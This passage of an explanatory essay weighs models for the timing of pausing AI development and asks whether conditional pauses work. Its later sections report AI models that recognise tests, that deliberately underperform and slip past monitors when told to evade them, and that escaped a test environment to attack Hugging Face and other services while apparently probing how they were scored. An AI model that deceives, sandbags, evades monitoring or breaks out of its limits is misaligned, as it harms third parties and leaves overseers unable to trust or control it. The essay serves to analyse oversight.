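An average of 40 remaining years gives *d*₀ = 0.025, and 1,400 years gives *d*₁ = 0.0007. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *s* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 19 percent. The table gives some of the delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk now 5 percent | Risk now 20 percent | Risk now 50 percent | Risk now 80 percent |
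|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10 percent | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long pause makes sense when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If the research is very slow, there is little reason to wait, and if it is very fast, a short pause is enough.

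Bostrom then changes three assumptions. People who value the near future more than the distant future should usually wait longer, because they care less about living for centuries. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, they should launch sooner. They should wait somewhat longer if an extra decade means less to someone who already has a thousand years ahead. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With moderate versions of all three changes, the best delay is still about eight years, after which the launch has about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

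Another model, by Bostrom, separates the time before AI is capable enough to deploy fully from a pause just before that deployment. Bostrom assumes that research during the pause would remove about 30 percent of the risk in the first 3.6 months and a quarter of the remainder over the next year, after which progress would slow sharply. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. It is often also better to start the pause sooner by developing capable AI faster, if developers can.

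The case for a short pause depends heavily on the assumption that research progresses fastest at the start. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no evidence for the particular rates assumed, since nobody has yet had such a system to study. If several hard problems all needed solving, the best pause could be much longer. Bostrom also finds that it could last decades if medicine without superintelligence greatly reduced death rates, though he does not estimate how likely that is.

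### How much his death rate matters

Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7 percent of the 8.2 billion alive. A one-year delay would therefore lead to at most as many expected deaths as a 0.7 percentage point increase in extinction risk, and it would lead to that many only if AI would have prevented every death that year.

In Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of the population dies each year, more than three times the real rate. He gets this figure by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left to live and that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, regardless of age. At that rate, 22 percent of the people alive today would be dead in ten years, compared with about 7 percent at the current death rate.

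The difference matters a great deal in his simple timing model. If the risk is 20 percent now and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait in the model is eight months. Putting the real death rate into the same formula raises that to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population will age. It also lowers the risk at which launching becomes the best choice from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The correction matters less in the versions where people are impatient for a much better life, because the delay in getting that life matters more to them than the danger of dying while they wait. But for people who mainly want to stay alive, his assumptions make waiting look far more dangerous than it is.

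### Whose preferences count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone. He considers Bostrom's silence on consent elitist, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Unlike a patient who can decline surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

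Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the gains and losses are shared. If a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, and he discusses how the best timing differs between groups. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young lose less by waiting. He thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. None of this settles whether it is acceptable to risk killing people who would rather wait.

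Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality, and that we would not be here if enough of them had.

In an online reply below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He also warns in the paper that its models do not support any particular policy by themselves. Häggström still fears that policymakers will use the conclusion and forget the restriction to existing people. His complaint about consent remains strong with or without that restriction, since it does not depend on how many future people there might be.

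### Counting future generations

If we also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify delay. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 100 times as many people will live in the future as are alive today. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.007 percentage points, even if it led to the loss of all 60 million lives. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, on a view that counts all possible future people equally, lowering the risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

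But counting future people makes any increase in risk equally important. If a pause raised the risk by 0.01 points because a careless rival took the lead, future people's interests would count against it. They would also lose if a pause became permanent and humanity never got the benefits of superintelligence. So counting them nearly removes the objection that a temporary delay causes deaths, but makes it much more important to know whether the pause would work.

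Barnett doubts that anyone should give future people so much weight. The argument assumes that twice as many good lives are twice as valuable, that lives in the distant future matter as much as present ones, and that new people can make up for the loss of those alive now. It also assumes that a civilisation that waited a very long time would turn out as well as one that did not. He finds this last assumption odd in people who fear AI will have the wrong values, because human values could also change for the worse over thousands of years.

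Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching superintelligence, assuming that a successful launch would remove them. In his model, people should wait as long as another year of safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by more than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that yearly risk were one in a thousand, waiting would make sense as long as each year of research raised the chance of success by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This can justify a much longer wait than Bostrom's model does, because the length of the wait depends on the risk of extinction rather than the deaths of individuals. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily it could become rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few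 percent.

Other economic models treat AI mainly as a source of growth. Bostrom summarises a 2024 study by the economist Charles Jones of how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. Suppose income grows by 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent. After 40 years people would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that everyone had died. Whether people should accept that risk depends on how much they value extra income once they are rich. If it soon stops mattering to them, they should stop using the AI early. Jones found that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates, because people can lose interest in extra income much sooner than in living longer.

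Economic growth might make humanity safer. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner used a model to argue that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so faster growth could shorten the period in which they can destroy themselves but do not yet spend enough to prevent it. This gives people who care about future generations a possible reason to go faster. The argument applies to AI only if the extra wealth pays for protection before the most dangerous systems arrive, which is harder if AI improves that much within a few years.

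Binder also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. A developer who would not launch at a 30 percent risk might therefore launch once better safety methods had cut it to 15 percent, although everyone else would prefer to wait until it was much lower. So a pause that produces good research can still end too early if developers alone decide when it ends.

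## Whether warning signs come in time to trigger a conditional pause

A conditional pause protects people only if tests detect danger early and developers then stop, and either step can fail. If tests catch 90 percent of dangerous systems, and developers stop 80 percent of the time when a test detects danger, only 72 percent of dangerous systems lead to a stop. With the invented losses used earlier (1,000 for a catastrophe, 200 for a pause and 5 for a test), someone who puts the chance of danger above about 46 percent should then pause at once instead of waiting for a test. With a perfect test and developers who always stopped, that threshold was 97.5 percent.

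### When the tests become too easy

Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, warned in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that once models could pass easy tests, such as questions about biological weapons, those tests would not show whether the models were dangerous. He therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passed these, he thought developers should assume it might well have the dangerous capability, because they would have no practical way left to check.

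METR's best-known measure of AI agents reached its limit in May 2026. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks were that long, and only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

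If a regulator had set a tripwire at a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, METR could not have reliably determined whether a model had crossed it. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, a rate that takes them from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months. METR also needs at least a week or two to test each model, and by early September it had published no time horizon for several well-known models, including GPT-5.5.

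Measurements within the range are rough too. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, and it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent. A 60 percent reduction again equals about five months of progress. Overstating the horizon would set off a tripwire too early, which wastes time but does not let a dangerous model through.

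METR extended its measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

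In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such charts make AI look more capable than it is. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. If Naam is right, a tripwire based on these tests could stop a company well before its models were dangerous, which would give a company that disliked the result a defensible reason to ignore it.

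### Models that recognise a test

Dangerous tendencies are harder to test for than capabilities, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. After this training, the models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

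After the training, however, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. A company that relied on the 0.4 percent figure might therefore underestimate how often its model would act covertly in ordinary use.

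The same doubt affects a test that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tasks that tempt the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence of better behaviour if Astra took the situation to be real, but much weaker evidence if it recognised that it was being tested.

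Developers also look for signs of bad intent in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that this had become harder with Astra, which, compared with Sol, has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

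But some of the evidence for Astra's better behaviour depends on monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If both models misbehaved equally often, but monitors caught 90 percent of Sol's violations and only 45 percent of Astra's, Astra would still receive half as many flags. The real drop in detection may be far smaller, and monitors can watch a model's actions as well as its reasoning. But a company can't conclude from the lower count that Astra behaves better until it knows what share of each model's violations its monitors miss.

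### What a "critical" rating requires at OpenAI

OpenAI published the first version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

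The April 2025 version no longer rated models' risk after safeguards were applied. A model with Critical capabilities needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at release. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

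Astra was the first model to test these rules at the top level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Astra got a perfect score on an existing benchmark, so OpenAI built another from 20 newer flaws, in case Astra had seen the old ones in training. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and released it two days later.

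OpenAI's defence is that the rule worked as written. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests that try to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other systems monitor for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model, and OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, so the company accepted some inconvenience to its customers.

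Still, OpenAI set the standard and judged whether it had met it. Karnofsky's version of an if-then commitment requires safeguards that reliably stop even a determined user. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the test requests, so safety depends on the other layers catching most of what the model lets through. The 2023 rules would also have required OpenAI to claim, before releasing Astra, that its safeguards lowered the model's risk by two levels, from critical to medium. The safeguards may have done so, but the current rules do not require that claim.

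OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was again rewriting its safety framework as its models approached the framework's thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model from any leading company crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to be careful with a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the written threshold matters less than the company's judgement at the time, and outsiders have less to rely on.

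### Anthropic's pledge and its early warning

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Its February 2026 policy dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Any current lead is probably a few months, as Bostrom notes, so the remaining promise may seldom apply. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

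Outside reviewers have found these reports useful but not always convincing. Anthropic argued in its February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR was more favourable about the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

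That threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. METR studied the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unpublished data and staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty.

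Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other people cannot properly check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His fear is reasonable, but withholding the evidence means that the public may have to take a warning on trust when it matters most.

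Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from a filing for the company's share sale. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold by itself. A safety margin is meant to take future models into account, but if METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the declaration came almost four months late.

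Development continued after the declaration. The restraint Anthropic announced that month consisted of the 14-day wait and the six-week training delay, and the company kept releasing models. A faster pace also leaves less time to react. If progress doubles in speed, a safety margin that used to give six months' notice gives only three, and a study like METR's, which took about 11 weeks, would use up most of that time. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, so even specialists looking for this danger did not foresee it.

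### The July attack and the stops that followed

The best-known incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks in an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the four. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board of their own, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

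People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its test environment and looked for ways around them, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. By 4 July, the agents had caused an outage in an internal system. The security team opened an incident the next day, repaired the weakness and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI's timeline, the evaluations then resumed. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

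OpenAI therefore had about a week's warning, but its staff treated the problem as a security fault to repair. A rule specifying which kinds of agent behaviour must stop an evaluation might have helped. A better test would not have helped much, because the staff already had the evidence.

Similarly, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. On 29 July the outside testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a similar mistake in one of its exercises, in which models had been able to reach the public internet and the name of a made-up target happened to match a real web address. Testing a system before deciding whether to pause can itself do harm, as the earlier example allowed.

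The companies responded with several stops.

| Stop | Cause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, August | Tests could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Several weeks |
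| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into three organisations | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, from September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Its planned public release | Still withheld in mid-November |

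OpenAI first stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs then resumed while the largest stayed on hold. OpenAI also halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code, and wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

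Before ending its September training pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

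Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

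### Did the companies stop in time?

Supporters of conditional commitments can take encouragement from these events. OpenAI's tests identified Astra's abilities before release, and the company delayed the model until it had stronger safeguards. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because of how it behaved in tests. No law required either decision, and both had a commercial cost. The damage in July was serious for the companies involved but far from catastrophic, and it led OpenAI to change how it trains models.

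A critic would answer that three of the five stops began after models had already broken into other companies or escaped their limits. Only the Astra delay began because a model approached a capability threshold the company had published in advance. The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume. On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run with new safeguards, another model got past its limits.

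Both accounts are accurate, and how useful the stops are depends on which danger worries you. If AI causes progressively larger accidents, companies that stop after each one and repair what failed may keep the risk tolerable. Eleven days can be enough to fix software. If the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover, as MIRI believes, stopping afterwards is useless, and 11 days is far too short to learn how to give a model the right goals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but does not expect careful operation to be enough for superintelligence.

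The stops also happened when companies had only a moderate amount to lose, so they are weak evidence of how companies would act with much more to lose. A company might pause for two weeks after an embarrassing incident, yet refuse to pause for two years after a test suggests that its next model could be dangerous. No leading AI company is yet known to have faced that second choice and paused.

### Tripwires that people might have set in 2020

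Some people who want a pause argue that the warning signs have already appeared. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which companies would act as if they had made their promises several years ago. A list of danger signs written in 2020 would probably have included an AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, at least in tests. Supporters conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place. They think it hardly matters whether a model clearly crossed a line or only came close, because looking potentially dangerous should be enough to justify a pause.

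Conditional pauses do have the weakness this argument describes. People set tripwires in advance because they expect to be tempted to ignore warning signs later, and behaviour that would once have alarmed them can come to seem normal if it appears gradually.

The natural reply is that people in 2020 knew less about which signs mattered. They might have expected an AI able to deceive its developers to be able to do much else, such as run a company or evade capture for months, but models began to deceive people in tests while they were still weak in many other ways. Suppose someone in 2020 gave a 20 percent chance that a future system would be dangerous, and expected to see deception in 90 percent of dangerous systems but only 10 percent of harmless ones. Seeing deception would have raised their estimate to 69 percent. If they have since learned that 80 percent of harmless systems also deceive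 people in some test, the same observation raises their estimate only from 20 to 22 percent, which gives them good reason to revise the tripwire.

This reply works better for past models than for future ones. The models that deceived people may have done little harm because they were weak, whatever their goals, so their record is poor evidence about what a much more capable model with the same habits would do. A list of tripwires written today as if in 2020 can also be biased by hindsight, since its author knows which signs have appeared and can leave out those that have not. But many people in 2020 would surely have counted hundreds of AI agents escaping a test and attacking another company as a reason to stop. When that happened, OpenAI stopped part of its work for two weeks.

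A company can have good reasons to move a tripwire, but it also has a financial interest in doing so. Outsiders can judge those reasons more easily if the company publishes them well before any model is close to triggering the tripwire and lets someone else approve the change. OpenAI announced its latest rewrite 11 days after telling the public that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.
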